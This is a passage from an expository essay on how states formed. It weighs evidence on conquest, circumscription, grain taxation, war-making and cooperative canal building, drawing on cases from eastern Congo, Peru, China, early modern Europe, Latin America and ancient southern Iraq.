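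The programme did not reduce gang rule even where it worked best, according to J-PAL, a research centre that promotes randomized trials. The gangs did not govern more in response either. This is consistent with gangs governing to keep the police away, and gang members told the researchers that municipal staff did not threaten them.

### How far the evidence applies to the first states

These groups operate inside a system of states, which affects both what they can take and what they hope for. The NDC-R copied its tax tokens from a colonial government. The FDLR lost its villages to an army with UN support, and Congolese rebels could hope for a commission in the national army if they caused enough trouble. The first rulers had no state to copy or join, so the rush to form new groups after Sun City probably has no parallel in their case. But they did have rivals who could drive them out, so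 the lesson of Kimia II probably applies to them.

Modern armed groups also differ from early rulers in where their income comes from. A militia that taxes coltan depends on buyers abroad, and a combo depends on drug users. Both can do well while the people around them stay poor. An early ruler who lived on his subjects' harvests had more reason to care how much they grew, so evidence from modern groups may lead us to underestimate how well a settled ruler would treat farmers. The effect of hidden wealth should apply more widely, because it depends only on whether a collector can see what people produce.

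Oppenheimer's foreign conquerors most resemble the external groups in Congo, which taxed and judged the villagers without making them measurably better off. But whether a group could protect a village and expected to stay mattered more consistently than whether it was local. Welfare rose under the army units, though their leaders rarely belonged to the village chief's ethnic group, and the FDLR's villages in Basile were safer while it ruled them, though it was foreign.

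None of these studies follows a group that became a state. They show armed groups settling where there is something to tax and protecting it, which supports the revenue claim. They also show groups fighting over mines, but on a much smaller scale than the conquest of a kingdom. Medellín's combos have governed for about two decades without trying to replace the city government, and they prefer to avoid its police. Evidently a gang can profit from keeping order for a long time without becoming a state.

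## How conquest reduces many polities to a few

Unlike gangs, which can stay small, kingdoms have tended to conquer one another. In his 1975 volume on European states, Tilly counted about five hundred more or less independent political units in Europe in 1500 and about twenty-five in 1900. China had gone through a similar change much earlier. In the third century BCE, Lü Buwei, chancellor of the kingdom of Qin, asked why the tens of thousands of states of about 2200 BCE had dwindled to 3,000 some six centuries later and to a handful in his own time (Fernández-Villaverde, Koyama and colleagues, *The Fractured-Land Hypothesis*, 2023).

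Both counts are rough. Lü was guessing about a distant past, and Tilly had to decide which units were independent. The Holy Roman Empire was arguably one polity in the tenth century but not in the eighteenth. Some European rulers also gained land by marriage or treaty, so the counts don't show how much of the reduction was due to war.

Consolidation is the reduction of many independent polities to a few or to one. War causes it only if the winner ends up ruling the losers and gains enough strength from them to help it win again.

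### Losers with nowhere to go

People have fought wars in many places where no state ever appeared, so war alone cannot explain states. Carneiro (1970), in *A Theory of the Origin of the State*, argued that the result of a war depends on whether the losers can leave. He compared the Nile, Tigris-Euphrates and Indus valleys with the Valley of Mexico and the valleys of Peru. Their altitude, rainfall and soil differed, but in each of them mountains, sea or desert enclosed the farmland, a condition he called environmental circumscription.

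He rejected Oppenheimer's theory of conquering herdsmen because states arose in the Americas without any herding nomads, and because such nomads appeared in the Old World only after the first states.

Carneiro contrasted Peru with the Amazon basin, where farmers had almost unlimited forest. Even in the more crowded areas, villages were at least 10 or 15 miles apart, and they often split before they reached 100 people. They fought frequently, but for revenge, women or prestige rather than land. A beaten village could move to another part of the forest and farm there about as well as before, so the victors had no good way to make it pay tribute. War therefore scattered people across the basin and kept their villages independent.

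The coast of Peru has about 78 short, narrow valleys, each with mountains behind it, the sea in front and desert on both sides. Carneiro admitted that he was inferring what happened there. He thought that small villages grew and split until they were farming all the good land in a valley. Terraces and irrigation added land, but too slowly, and the villages began to fight over it. A beaten village now had nowhere to go, so if the victors let it stay, it had to pay them tribute or join their polity. Villages became chiefdoms, in which one chief rules several villages, and chiefdoms conquered one another until one of them held the whole valley. Valley kingdoms then fought each other, and the process ended with the Inca empire.

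Tribute helped the winners to grow. Carneiro believed that every independent village could produce more food than it did, but would do so only when a conqueror demanded it. The surplus supported warriors and officials, most of whom owed their posts to success in war. Conquest did not always require a battle. The Incas had a policy of trying persuasion first, and many small chiefdoms probably gave in to the threat of force.

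One apparent exception was the Amazon River. In the 1500s travellers found chiefs ruling many communities along its banks, although forest stretched for hundreds of miles behind them. Carneiro argued that floods left fertile silt by the river, which was also full of fish and turtles, so defeated communities would rather submit than move inland. He also adopted the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon's idea of social circumscription, in which neighbours block the way out. No mountains or deserts enclosed the Yanomamö villages of Venezuela, but those in the middle of the territory were larger, fought more and had stronger headmen than those at the edge.

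These additions let the theory cover more cases, but they make it harder to refute, since most well-populated places have either unusually good land or close neighbours. In *Circumscription Theory of the Origins of the State* (2016), Zinkina, Korotayev and Andreev argue that hardly any group in the pre-industrial world had free land to move to. In their view, Amazonia was an exception because Old World diseases and colonial wars had emptied it. They point to the highlands of New Guinea, where people farmed for five or six thousand years in dense, enclosed settlements, apparently without forming a chiefdom.

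They also compared the aims of war in 166 societies:

| Levels of government above the village | Societies | Fought to subjugate people or territory | Fought for land | Fought for plunder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72 | 1% | 18% | 58% |
| 1 | 43 | 12% | 44% | 72% |
| 2 | 22 | 41% | 36% | 86% |
| 3 | 18 | 61% | 39% | 44% |
| 4 | 11 | 82% | 27% | 27% |

Zinkina and colleagues conclude that wars of conquest are a result of centralized government rather than its cause. The table isn't enough to establish this, because a village that conquered its neighbours would gain a level of government and no longer be counted in the top row. The villages in that row had also stayed independent long enough for ethnographers to describe them, so many may have been in places where conquest was difficult. Still, if villages usually became larger polities through conquest, more than one in 72 should have been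 attempting it.

Carneiro later proposed a route to the first chiefdoms that did not need conquest. Allied villages chose a war leader, who gave up a little less of his power after each war and finally refused to give up any. Zinkina and colleagues think this version does not need circumscription, but circumscription could still explain why the villagers put up with such a leader instead of moving away.

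Conquest looks more important once chiefdoms exist. In *Answers to Critiques*, Carneiro cites Mexico's Valley of Oaxaca, which is surrounded by mountains. Three rival chiefdoms shared the valley between 700 and 100 BCE, until one established itself on the summit of Monte Albán and united the valley by conquest.

David Schönholzer and Pieter François tested the geographical part of the theory with global data. They divided the world into cells and compared the productivity of each cell's soil with that of the land around it, as Heldring (2025) describes in *Historical Government*. A cell scores high if anyone who leaves it must move to much worse land. High-scoring cells were more likely to develop early states, and the result also held for samples of societies and archaeological sites. According to the blog post *The Origins of States*, the Nile valley and Oaxaca score high, and the American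 Midwest scores low.

The test supports Carneiro on where states arose, but not necessarily on how, because people who can't easily leave are easier to conquer but also have more reason to build things together. Among societies that did not yet have a state, 76 percent of the circumscribed ones had public goods such as food stores or irrigation, compared with 20 percent of the others. These public goods came before the state in every region of early states that Schönholzer and François studied. Organized warfare usually did too, but in Egypt the signs of conflict appear only after the state.

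There is better evidence that circumscription helps rulers stay in power. Mayoral and Olsson (2024), in *Floods, droughts, and environmental circumscription in early state development*, compared different periods of ancient Egyptian history, so the country's permanent features can't explain the result. They used Nile floods to measure how productive the valley was and rainfall to measure conditions in the land around it. Rulers kept their thrones longer when conditions in the valley were much better than those outside it, which gave their subjects less to gain by leaving.

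### How one victory leads to the next

Economists describe the odds of a war with a contest function. If a polity of strength a fights one of strength b, its chance of winning is

p = a^m / (a^m + b^m)

The exponent m determines how much relative strength affects who wins a war. At m = 0 both sides are equally likely to win, and at very high values of m the stronger side almost always wins.

Suppose a polity of strength 60 fights a neighbour of strength 40. It wins 60 percent of the time at m = 1 and about 84 percent at m = 4. If it wins and absorbs the loser, its strength rises to 100, and its chance of beating another neighbour of strength 40 rises to 71 percent at m = 1 and 97.5 percent at m = 4.

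Now suppose that it has five such neighbours and fights them one after another. Its chance of beating all five depends on both decisiveness and absorption:

| | m = 1 | m = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| It gains no strength from its victories | 8% | 41% |
| It absorbs each loser | 23% | 81% |

When strength is decisive and winners absorb losers, the first war matters most. A polity with an 84 percent chance of winning the first of five wars has an 81 percent chance of winning all of them. Even a peaceful ruler may feel he has to go to war too, because a neighbour who wins elsewhere will be stronger by the time he attacks.

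If every war ended in absorption, each would remove one polity, so the number would fall to one even at m = 0. Decisiveness would only affect who survived and how early anyone could tell. Decisiveness matters more when the loser gives up a single province, as in most real wars. Weaker polities can then take back their provinces, unless they win so rarely that their losses add up.

### What can stop the winner

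The example assumes that the winner gains all of the loser's strength, but conquered people may resist, and a conqueror needs troops to hold them down. Suppose the polity of 60 gains only 10 from its first conquest and has to leave 20 of its own strength there. It then has 50 left to fight the next neighbour, and at m = 4 its chance of winning is 71 percent. That is lower than before it conquered anyone, so its ruler has reason to stop.

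Distance reduces the strength a conqueror can use. In their simulations of Eurasian history, Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues assume that a polity can send only about a third of its resources across the sea. A power of strength 100 could then bring only 33 against an island of strength 40, and would win about 32 percent of the time. Against the same opponent on land, it would win 97.5 percent of the time.

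Defenders also gain from walls and difficult ground. The military historian Trevor Dupuy's formula implies that a defender behind obstacles has roughly twice the combat power of an equal attacker. A neighbour of 40 then fights as if it had 80, so the polity of 60 wins only 24 percent of the time. A polity that has grown to 100 still wins 71 percent of the time against the same neighbour, so defences best preserve a system of small states when they prevent the first conquests. New weapons can remove this protection. Russia did not begin its conquest of Siberia until it had gunpowder.

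The remaining states can also combine against the strongest, which scholars of international relations call balancing. Suppose the strongest state has a strength of 100 and its three neighbours have 40 each. At m = 4, one neighbour alone would beat it 2.5 percent of the time, two together 29 percent and all three 67 percent. They need all three for a better than even chance, but each would rather leave the fighting to the other two. If they wait until the strongest state has grown to 200, all three together would win only 11 percent of the time. Each may then do better to side with it, which is called bandwagoning.

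Danger can produce unlikely alliances. In 1536 Francis I of France, a Catholic, allied with the Ottoman sultan Suleiman against the Catholic emperor Charles V. Before 1914 republican France was tsarist Russia's closest ally.

### Qin and Europe

Qin conquered Qi, the last independent kingdom in northern China, in 221 BCE. No ruler since the Romans has come close to governing most of Europe for long. The geographer Jared Diamond popularized the explanation that mountains and an indented coastline divided Europe, while China was easier to cross. The historian Philip Hoffman objected that China is much more mountainous than Europe. Mountains cover over 37 percent of modern China and little more than 10 percent of Europe.

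Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues used a simulation to test whether the location of the mountains mattered more than their number. They divided the world into hexagonal cells with a radius of 28 kilometres, about a day's walk. Each cell began as an independent polity in 1000 BCE, and the simulation ran to 1500 CE in five-year steps. Cells with productive land were more likely to be involved in wars.

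The model uses the contest function with m = 1 but adds a chance that nobody wins. On flat ground in a mild climate, a polity of strength 60 beats one of strength 40 in 60 percent of wars. In a very rugged cell, two-thirds of wars end in stalemate, so the stronger side wins 20 percent of the time and the weaker side 13 percent. The winner takes only one of the loser's cells. Cells on a polity's borders can also break away, especially where the terrain is difficult and the border is long. Because Europe has a long coastline, an empire covering it would have to annex an area about twice the size of Austria every 250 years to make up for these losses, while an empire covering China would have to annex an area half the size of Austria.

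The index of unification is the sum of the squares of each polity's share of a region's cells. It is 1 if a single polity holds everything and 0.2 if five hold equal shares. Across 30 simulations, China's index passed 0.5 after about 1,500 simulated years and approached 1 by the end, when Europe's was still around 0.2. Europe's mountains separated several core areas of similar size, including Spain, Italy and France. China's mountains were mostly in the south and west, which left the large, fertile plain in the north in one piece. A state that united this plain had more resources than any rival.

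Further experiments with the model removed parts of the geography. Making land equally productive everywhere hardly changed the results. Without barriers of terrain, climate or sea, Europe unified too, but a few centuries after China. The two regions unified at a similar pace only when both the barriers and the differences in land were removed. In the model, however, removing the barriers also stops cells from breaking away, so the last two experiments describe conquerors who never lose a province to revolt.

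The political scientist Victoria Hui disputes that geography destined China for unity. In *War and State Formation in Ancient China and Early Modern Europe* (2005), she argues that Europe's division was highly contingent too. She stresses Qin's reforms, which included conscription and land registration, and its skill in dividing its enemies. European kings, by contrast, often relied on loans and hired soldiers, which weakened them in the long run. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues answer that other Chinese states of the time adopted similar reforms, and that all ten dynasties that ruled most or all of China proper began north of the Yangtze.

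That record is good evidence that the north had a lasting advantage, but it doesn't refute Hui's point about strategy, because rulers in the simulation don't form alliances or plan campaigns. The authors expect that adding strategy would strengthen their results, because Europe had several centres that could combine against a would-be conqueror, whereas they think this was probably never workable in China. They cite the third century CE, when the kingdoms of Wu and Shu held off Wei, their stronger northern rival, only until it recovered. But the Warring States period before Qin's victory lasted about 250 years, which is a long time for several states to survive if they could not combine against the strongest at all. The north's advantage may explain why someone was likely to unite China without explaining why Qin did so in 221 BCE.

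The simulation also makes China more stable than it really was. The Qin dynasty lasted only 15 years, and China was united for 1,142 of the 2,132 years between 221 BCE and 1911. In the simulation, an empire loses its border cells one at a time. The simulation includes nothing like the decay at the centre that Ibn Khaldun described, which can break up a whole empire within a generation.

After the Romans, Charles V came closest to ruling Europe, but he gained his lands mainly through inheritance and his family's marriages. He had to fight the Ottomans, the French and the Protestant princes of Germany, and could not concentrate on any of them. When he abdicated, he divided his lands between his son and his brother. Louis XIV and Napoleon relied more on conquest, and coalitions led by Britain stopped them both.

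### A single world state?

Carneiro thought the process would continue until only one state was left. In 1978 he estimated that the world had several hundred thousand independent polities around 1000 BCE, and he projected that their decline would lead to a world state by about the year 2300. His theory gives this some support, since people who lose a war today have no empty land to move to.

But the number of states has risen recently. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and now has 193, mainly because empires broke apart, and Europe has over forty states where Tilly counted about twenty-five in 1900. Carneiro described similar reversals in Peru, where he wrote that states had sometimes split back into chiefdoms, and perhaps even into villages, before the trend towards unity prevailed. The Inca empire was the last step in his sequence, but the Spanish destroyed it in the sixteenth century,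 and several countries now share its territory.

Heldring found similar reversals in Seshat, a database of historical societies. At every level of political complexity, polities were at least as likely to become simpler or disappear as to stay the same or become more complex. This is evidence against a steady climb towards larger and more complex states. It counts less clearly against Carneiro's projection, because larger polities may have absorbed some of those that disappeared.

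A more basic problem is that most of the decline Carneiro measured came from states and chiefdoms absorbing villages. Villages were seldom strong enough to resist a state, and seldom had allies who could help. The states that remain are much larger, and some have nuclear weapons, so an attempt to conquer them all would meet far stronger resistance. They could still merge by federation, but a trend produced by conquest is weak evidence of whether they would agree to do so.

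## Testing whether war and plunder made states

Tilly wrote in 1975 that "war made the state, and the state made war". Testing this claim only on states that lasted would introduce survivorship bias, which means drawing conclusions from the cases that survived when the failures are missing from the record. France, Britain and Prussia all fought often and became strong, which seems to support Tilly. But the dukes of Burgundy also fought often, and after the last of them died in battle in 1477, France and the Habsburgs divided most of his lands.

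Suppose a continent has 100 equal states, and 50 of them pair off and fight. Each side has an even chance of winning and taking all the other's land. A historian who looks only at the survivors will find 25 states that fought and doubled in size, and 50 that stayed at peace and did not grow. War will seem an excellent way to build a state, although each ruler who fought was as likely to lose everything as to double his land. War did make the winners larger, but the historian would be wrong to conclude that fighting was good for a state.

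Researchers can avoid this mistake by following every state until it disappears, or by looking for wars whose losers survived. They can do neither for the first states, which formed before anyone kept records.

### Grain and the first states

In *The Origin of the State*, Mayshar, Moav and Pascali (2021) argue that the rise of states depended more on whether rulers could take farmers' food than on whether farming produced enough surplus to support rulers, which is the usual explanation. Cereals ripen at about the same time and keep for months in a granary, so a tax collector knows when to come and what he will find. Farmers can leave roots such as cassava in the ground until they need them, and cassava rots soon after harvest.

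The main test uses 952 societies from the *Ethnographic Atlas*, which mostly describes peoples of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Societies that lived mainly on cereals had on average 0.7 more levels of government above the local community than other societies. But states may have led to cereal farming, if rulers ordered their subjects to grow grain. To deal with this, Mayshar and colleagues used only the crop differences they could predict from how much better the local land suited cereals than roots. The estimate then rose to about 1.2 levels, roughly the difference between a tribe and a small chiefdom. Once they took cereals into account, fertile land had no clear effect on levels of government. They found similar patterns in data on national governments, ancient cities and archaeological sites. In the University of Warwick's *Study sheds new light on the origin of civilisation*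 (2022), Mayshar describes land that suits productive roots as "a curse of plenty", because it prevented states from emerging.

Cook, Duprey and colleagues (2023) reproduced the results from the *Atlas* almost exactly, but found that they depended on debatable choices. The original comparison group included peoples who did not farm at all and would tend to have few chiefs whatever crop suited their land. When Cook and colleagues left these peoples out and compared societies within the same continent, the effect of cereals was no longer statistically significant. Societies that depended more on farming of any kind did have more levels of government. In the model that also included fertility, capping the most extreme 3 percent of the figures for cereals' advantage halved the estimate. The *Journal of Political Economy*, which had published the original article, accepted a version of this criticism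 in 2025. The criticism doesn't cover the other data sets, so the cereal theory may still be right, but the *Atlas* is weak evidence that cereals mattered and fertility did not.

The *Atlas* also suffers from survivorship bias. It overrepresents isolated peoples, and it can't include villages that a neighbouring state absorbed centuries before anyone described them. If those villages usually grew grain, the remaining societies may be misleading about the effects of growing it.

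Even a firm link between cereals and government would not prove that the first rulers were plunderers. Stored grain attracts robbers as well as tax collectors, so farmers who store it have more reason to want protection. They may also want a government for other reasons, such as to build canals, which seem to have prompted early states in southern Iraq. The armed groups in eastern Congo show that people who live by force respond to how easily they can tax something. This makes the theory plausible but doesn't show how the first states began.

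### Larger powers and smaller states

Early modern Europe has much better records. In *War Did Make States* (2023), Cederman, Galano Toro and colleagues matched maps of European borders at five-year intervals from 1490 to 1790 with a list of 346 wars between states. They counted land as a war gain if a state took it during or just after a war against its previous owner. They also measured territorial concentration as the chance that two randomly chosen places belong to the same state, the same index used in the simulation of China and Europe. It rose from 9 percent in 1490 to 23 percent in 1790.

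War explains the growth of some great powers better than others. Prussia and Russia gained most of their new land by fighting. The Habsburgs first expanded largely through marriage, then took huge areas in the southeast from the Ottomans. France gained somewhat more land peacefully than through war during these three centuries.

Cederman and colleagues then examined every possible pair of states in each five-year period. Larger states tended to gain land from smaller ones, and gained it much faster in wartime. States that had gained land through war gained more in later wars, whereas earlier peaceful gains made much less difference. One victory thus made the next more likely, though distance and rough terrain slowed this process.

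The study reduces survivorship bias by including each state until it disappears, but its evidence about losers is less consistent. In the analysis of pairs of states, those that had lost land in earlier wars lost more in later ones, but this pattern was not clear in each state's total losses. Wars were more likely to eliminate small states than large ones, although large states disappeared more often in peacetime. Many states ended through dynastic unions rather than conquest.

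These comparisons cannot fully separate the effect of war from other causes of growth. A growing population, for instance, might have made a state both larger and more aggressive. The researchers partly addressed this by comparing each pair of states with itself at different times, and past war gains still predicted further gains. When they did the same for individual states, the link was too weak to distinguish from chance. But they probably missed some of the effect of force, because they counted land that a weak state gave up under threat as a peaceful gain.

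They took most of their border data from Abramson's *The Economic Origins of the Territorial State* (2016), which had reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Abramson counted as a state any unit that could tax, had its own executive and was free of foreign occupation, and followed these states from 1100 to 1790. The median state shrank from about 15,100 square kilometres to about 290. Small states also lasted longer. Among states that had survived for a century, one at the 75th percentile of size was about a third less likely to survive the next period than one at the 25th. This pattern did not change as armies grew and cannon became more powerful, although both developments should have ruined small states if Tilly was right.

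Both studies can be correct because one measures the typical state and the other the typical place. Imagine ten states with 10 units of land each. One conquers four of its neighbours and now holds half the land. The rulers of the other five each divide their state equally between two sons. There are now eleven states, and the median state is half as large as before. Yet the chance that two random places belong to the same state has risen from 10 percent to 27.5 percent.

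The brothers who inherited the German county of Nassau, for example, split it in 1255, and one of the halves split into three in 1303. So war enlarged the great powers without removing most of the small states. In Abramson's data, the number of states fell only from 263 in 1490 to 215 in 1790. By this count, most of the much larger decline that Tilly described came after 1790.

Territorial concentration jumped during the Napoleonic wars and stayed above 30 percent throughout the nineteenth century. It reached about 37 percent in the Second World War, then fell to 17 percent after the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia broke up, its lowest level since the early seventeenth century. Cederman and colleagues suggest that nationalism and norms against conquest may explain this reversal, and they warn against applying Tilly's theory to Europe today.

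### Towns that could pay for armies

Abramson argues that small states survived because their towns were rich enough to hire soldiers. Genoa raised an army of 40,000 in 1295, while the French army numbered about 14,000 at the end of the Hundred Years War, a century and a half later. In the fifteenth century Venice had 60 percent more revenue than France.

Europe's small states clustered in a belt of towns from the Low Countries through the Rhineland to northern Italy, while larger states formed around it. This pattern doesn't show that towns caused the fragmentation, since towns may have grown well in places that were already small independent states. To test for cause, Abramson divided the map into squares of 10,000 square kilometres and looked at changes in temperature that made it easier or harder to grow wheat. Squares that could feed more people had larger towns. The results imply that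 doubling the number of townspeople in a square added between 0.4 and 0.9 states there.

This method assumes that temperature affected states only through the growth of towns. If Mayshar and colleagues are right about cereals, good wheat land also helped rulers collect taxes, which would violate that assumption. Abramson calculated that the result would hold despite a moderate direct effect of this kind, but not a very large one.

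Towns also joined together for protection. The political scientist Hendrik Spruyt treats city leagues and city-states as rivals of the territorial state rather than early versions of it. Abramson counts the member towns as separate states, because a league such as the Hansa, an association of northern trading towns, could do little more than expel a member that refused to pay. The Hansa could not compel all its members to join its war against Denmark in 1360. The Swabian league in southern Germany could raise more than 12,000 infantry, but needed the consent of forty-odd commissioners to manoeuvre in battle. It lost to a smaller force at Döffingen in 1388.

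The leagues had trouble using their strength, not raising it. Spruyt also criticizes Tilly for tying survival too closely to fighting, since weak states often survived through alliances and bargaining. Counting war gains won't capture these methods well, because when they succeed, the border stays where it was.

### Heirs, bishops and borrowed institutions

Another explanation for Europe's large states is royal marriage and inheritance. In *Beyond the Tilly Thesis*, Gorski and Sharma criticize the view that strong states grew by swallowing weak ones. They argue that kings wanted above all to extend their family line, and that larger states emerged when families stopped dividing their lands and left everything to the eldest son. This fits the early Habsburgs and much of the growth of France. Cederman and colleagues reply that many royal marriages were arranged in peace treaties, so some of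 the land that dynasties gained reflected the balance of military power. They add that lands gained by marriage often kept their autonomy, which limited what the new ruler could collect from them.

Political scientist Anna Grzymala-Busse traces European state institutions to the medieval church, an argument covered in Duck of Minerva's *Recentering the Catholic Church in European State Transformation*. In this account, kings copied the church's courts and administrative methods well before the costly wars that Tilly emphasized, and war sometimes interrupted the growth of states. Her argument mainly concerns where government offices came from, so war may still explain why kings later needed so many more of them.

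Huang and Kang argue that Korea and Japan formed states in the first millennium by emulating China, rather than under pressure from war. These cases show that a country can acquire a bureaucracy without fighting for its survival. They are weaker evidence that a bureaucracy can first develop without war, because Korea and Japan copied China, whose rulers had developed many of their bureaucratic institutions during the Warring States period.

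### When money began to decide battles

Tilly's argument is often summarized as "more war, more state", but that misreads his later work, according to another post on Duck of Minerva. The summary is wrong as a general rule, since medieval Europe had many wars and few strong states. Gennaioli and Voth (2015), in *State Capacity and Military Conflict*, propose that war began to build states only when winning came to depend on money.

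Suppose two rulers collect 100 and 60 a year, and the winner of a war would take both revenues, less a tenth that the fighting destroys, leaving 144. If revenue doesn't affect who wins, each ruler has an even chance and expects to end up with 72. The poorer ruler gains from attacking, and the richer one has little reason to improve his tax system, because another 10 of revenue would add only 4.5 to what he expects to have after the war.

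If the richer ruler instead has an 80 percent chance of winning, he expects about 115 and the poorer one about 29. The richer ruler then gains from attacking, and extra revenue improves his odds. The poorer ruler would also like more revenue, but if powerful nobles or provinces make it expensive to collect, he may do better to stop competing. In this model, expensive war strengthens unified states and can weaken divided ones.

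Gennaioli and Voth describe how war became expensive after 1500. Cannon could quickly destroy medieval walls, so rulers built low, thick fortifications to withstand them. The fortress at Besançon cost so much that Louis XIV allegedly asked whether it was made of gold. Rulers also began to train soldiers in peacetime and keep permanent navies.

To test the model, Gennaioli and Voth collected data on 374 European battles between 1500 and 1800. Before 1650, the richer power won less than half the time, and a larger advantage in revenue did not help. After 1650, the richer power won more often, especially when its advantage was large. But the statistical analysis includes only 38 battles from before 1650. Its estimates of how much money mattered in each period are so imprecise that the difference between them could easily be due to chance.

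Tax records fit the idea that states diverged. Between 1500 and the late eighteenth century, annual taxes per person in England rose from 1.5 days of an urban worker's wages to 15.5. In the Ottoman Empire they fell from 1.7 to 1.5. After 1650, taxes fell relative to wages in about a third of half-century periods for divided states and an eighth for cohesive ones. These figures come from a few dozen observations, and one measure of division is the size of a state's territory, which war could change. Gennaioli and Voth say they are checking whether the data are consistent with their model, not proving causation.

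The study's sample includes Poland, which fell behind and eventually disappeared, so it doesn't consist only of winners. But it covers just 17 states and omits most of the small states that vanished. The study is therefore more informative about why great powers diverged than about why small states survived.

### Defeated states that survived

In nineteenth-century Latin America, the losers of wars kept their independence, so researchers can observe what defeat did to them. Schenoni (2021), in *Bringing War Back in*, used data from 1865 to 1913 to compare Latin American countries' railways and government revenue before and after six wars. Railways let a government move troops and officials, and revenue measures how much it could collect.

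With controls for wealth, trade and other differences, defeat reduced a country's railways by about 391 miles of track and its revenue per person by a fifth. The average country had 2,025 miles of track in 1900. The effect on track is very uncertain, however, with estimates ranging from 1,719 miles in the simplest model to 12 in the strictest. Argentina, Brazil and Mexico were all on the winning side and had far more room for railways than Paraguay or Honduras, which may explain part of the largest estimate. Schenoni reports that defeat also reduced track per square mile.

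The comparison assumes that the defeated countries would have developed like the rest if they had not lost. Schenoni argues that chance played a large part in these wars and finds no sign that the losers were falling behind beforehand. Paraguay did not look like a failing state in 1864. Its government owned a foundry, a shipyard and 90 percent of the land, and its army of about 40,000 was larger than its opponents' armies combined. Paraguay won a major battle in 1866 but lost the war after its fortress at Humaitá fell in 1868. The army shrank from 70,000 at its height to 2,500, and in the 1880s the government sold most of the public land.

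Schenoni believes that the lasting damage came from a change in who held power. War had strengthened politicians in the capital who wanted a central army and national taxes. Defeat discredited them, and the local landowners and strongmen who replaced them kept the government weak. In Peru, President Manuel Pardo had organized the first national census in 1876 and created a centralized National Guard. After early defeats by Chile in 1879, his party's old enemy Nicolás de Piérola seized power and sold the national railways to foreign creditors. A later government left each of Peru's 18 departments to collect its own taxes. The Chilean state, by contrast, laid 2,000 miles of track in six years.

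This political change is hard to separate from the other effects of losing. Paraguay lost much of its population, and Chile took the nitrate fields that had enriched Peru. To estimate what would have happened without defeat, Schenoni combined other Latin American countries into a composite for each loser that had developed similarly before the war. Both losers fell behind their composites afterward. This supports the claim that defeat did long-term harm, but it doesn't show how much of the harm came from politics rather than from lost people and land.

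The sociologist Miguel Centeno argued that war did not build strong states in Latin America because its wars were few and limited, and governments paid for them with foreign loans and customs duties. Schenoni answers that between 1820 and 1914 Latin America had eight wars between states and Europe eleven. The Latin American wars lasted 25 months on average, compared with 6 in Europe, and killed a larger share of the population. Centeno's description fits the twentieth century better. According to Broadstreet's *How War Made the State*, an account of Schenoni's later book, the region has had no major war since the Chaco War of 1932–35.

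*Beyond Colonialism* (Cambridge University Press, 2025) presents the outcomes of wars as the key to differences in state capacity worldwide. Six wars in one region can't establish so broad a claim, especially since defeated states elsewhere often did not survive to be compared.

### When war builds a state and when it ruins one

A war is more likely to strengthen a government that has to pay for it with taxes raised at home. The political scientist Didac Queralt compared wars that nineteenth-century governments fought when they could borrow abroad with those they fought when international lending had suddenly stopped. The countries that had to fight without foreign loans later had better tax systems. A credit crisis in London had little to do with the quality of a distant borrower's tax offices, so this is better evidence than a simple comparison of governments that borrowed with governments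 that taxed. Plunder can also spare a ruler from taxing his own people. During the Thirty Years' War, Sweden took so much from the German lands it occupied that it hardly had to raise taxes at home.

The government must also be able to collect more revenue when it needs to. *Military Rivalries, Alliances and Taxation* lists several conditions for this that scholars have proposed, including social cohesion, inclusive institutions and a state that is already fairly strong. Poland lacked a fairly strong state when it most needed one. Its assembly of nobles had to approve reforms unanimously, so a few members who expected to lose from them could block a larger army or higher taxes. War exposed this weakness without giving the king a way to overcome it.

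Land also has to be scarce enough to be worth defending. Jeffrey Herbst, who studied state formation in Africa, argued that rulers there had less reason to fight over territory because populations were sparse. This resembles Carneiro's account of the Amazon, where defeated villagers could move elsewhere. But war did lead to tax systems in some parts of Africa. Dincecco, Fenske and Onorato found that war there produced what they call special-interest states, which collected a lot of revenue but also had a lot of internal conflict.

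Victory helps a state, but a state can also recover from losing a war if the people who still want to build it remain in charge. After Prussia conquered Silesia from Austria in 1740, it replaced private tax collectors with salaried officials and more than doubled the province's tax revenue. In Austria, Maria Theresa kept her throne and reformed the tax system to pay for a larger army, which grew from 62,000 men in 1700 to 253,000 in 1780. In Paraguay and Peru, however, defeat brought the opponents of central government to power.

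## States and federations founded by agreement

Olson claimed that no large society obtained order by agreement among its members. The best reply is that the parties to an agreement can be groups. If a million people live in ten provinces, ten delegates can negotiate for them, and each province receives about a tenth of the gain from order, whereas an individual would receive about a millionth. The provinces can also watch one another, as families do in a small band. Olson's claim is therefore weakest where people already belonged to a few organized groups that needed something none of them could provide alone.

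### Canals in southern Iraq

Some of the first states may have begun by agreement. Southern Iraq gets too little rain to grow crops without irrigation, and around 3000 BCE people could farm only near the rivers. In about 2850 BCE, a surge of water broke through a river's banks and the river changed course. Such shifts typically moved the water 30 to 40 kilometres away. The farmers left behind could follow it, take up herding or dig a canal, but a canal that long needed the work of several communities.

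Allen, Bertazzini and Heldring (2023), in *The Economic Origins of Government*, used this shift to test two competing theories. If rulers set up states to live off farmers, new states should have formed along the rivers, where there were still harvests to take. If communities set up states to solve shared problems, new ones should have formed where the river had moved away.

The researchers divided the plain into 5-by-5-kilometre squares and followed 932 of them through five archaeological periods, from 3900 to 2700 BCE. They compared squares that lost their river with squares whose access to water hadn't changed. The two sets had developed similarly before the shift.

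| Outcome | Estimated effect of losing the river | Average over the five periods |
|---|---|---|
| Square belongs to a state | +14 points | 6% |
| Square has a canal within 5 km | +12 points | 28% |
| Nearest city has a defensive wall | +11 points | 14% |
| Nearest city has clay tablets, a sign of tribute | +21 points | 19% |
| Palaces, temples and ziggurats in the nearest city | +0.44 | 0.70 |

Almost all of the first effect came from new states, such as Nippur, Adab and Umma, rather than from old ones that expanded.

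Allen and colleagues interpret this as cooperation. Before the shift, extended families called lineages had settled their own disputes and dug their own small canals. In this account, the new governments did the same work between lineages, acting through the lineage heads. The word *lugal* ("big man") came to mean the head of the ruling lineage, and appears on the surviving tablets only after the shift. States also formed mainly where cooperation brought the largest gains. The effect was 18 points where settlement had been dense and 3 where it had been sparse. It was 22 points where villages lay along the slope of the plain, so that one canal could serve several, and about zero where each village would have needed its own.

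Someone who holds a predatory theory of the state could accept all of these figures. A canal lets desert produce barley that can be taxed, so a stationary bandit would have reason to dig one. He would also prefer dense settlements and a canal that served several villages. Once the canal was running, he could cut off anyone who refused to pay, and the desert would make it hard to leave, as in Carneiro's theory. Only one city had a wall just before the shift and nine had one afterwards, which suggests that people in the new cities expected attacks. Officials recorded tribute on the tablets, but these records don't show that people paid it willingly.

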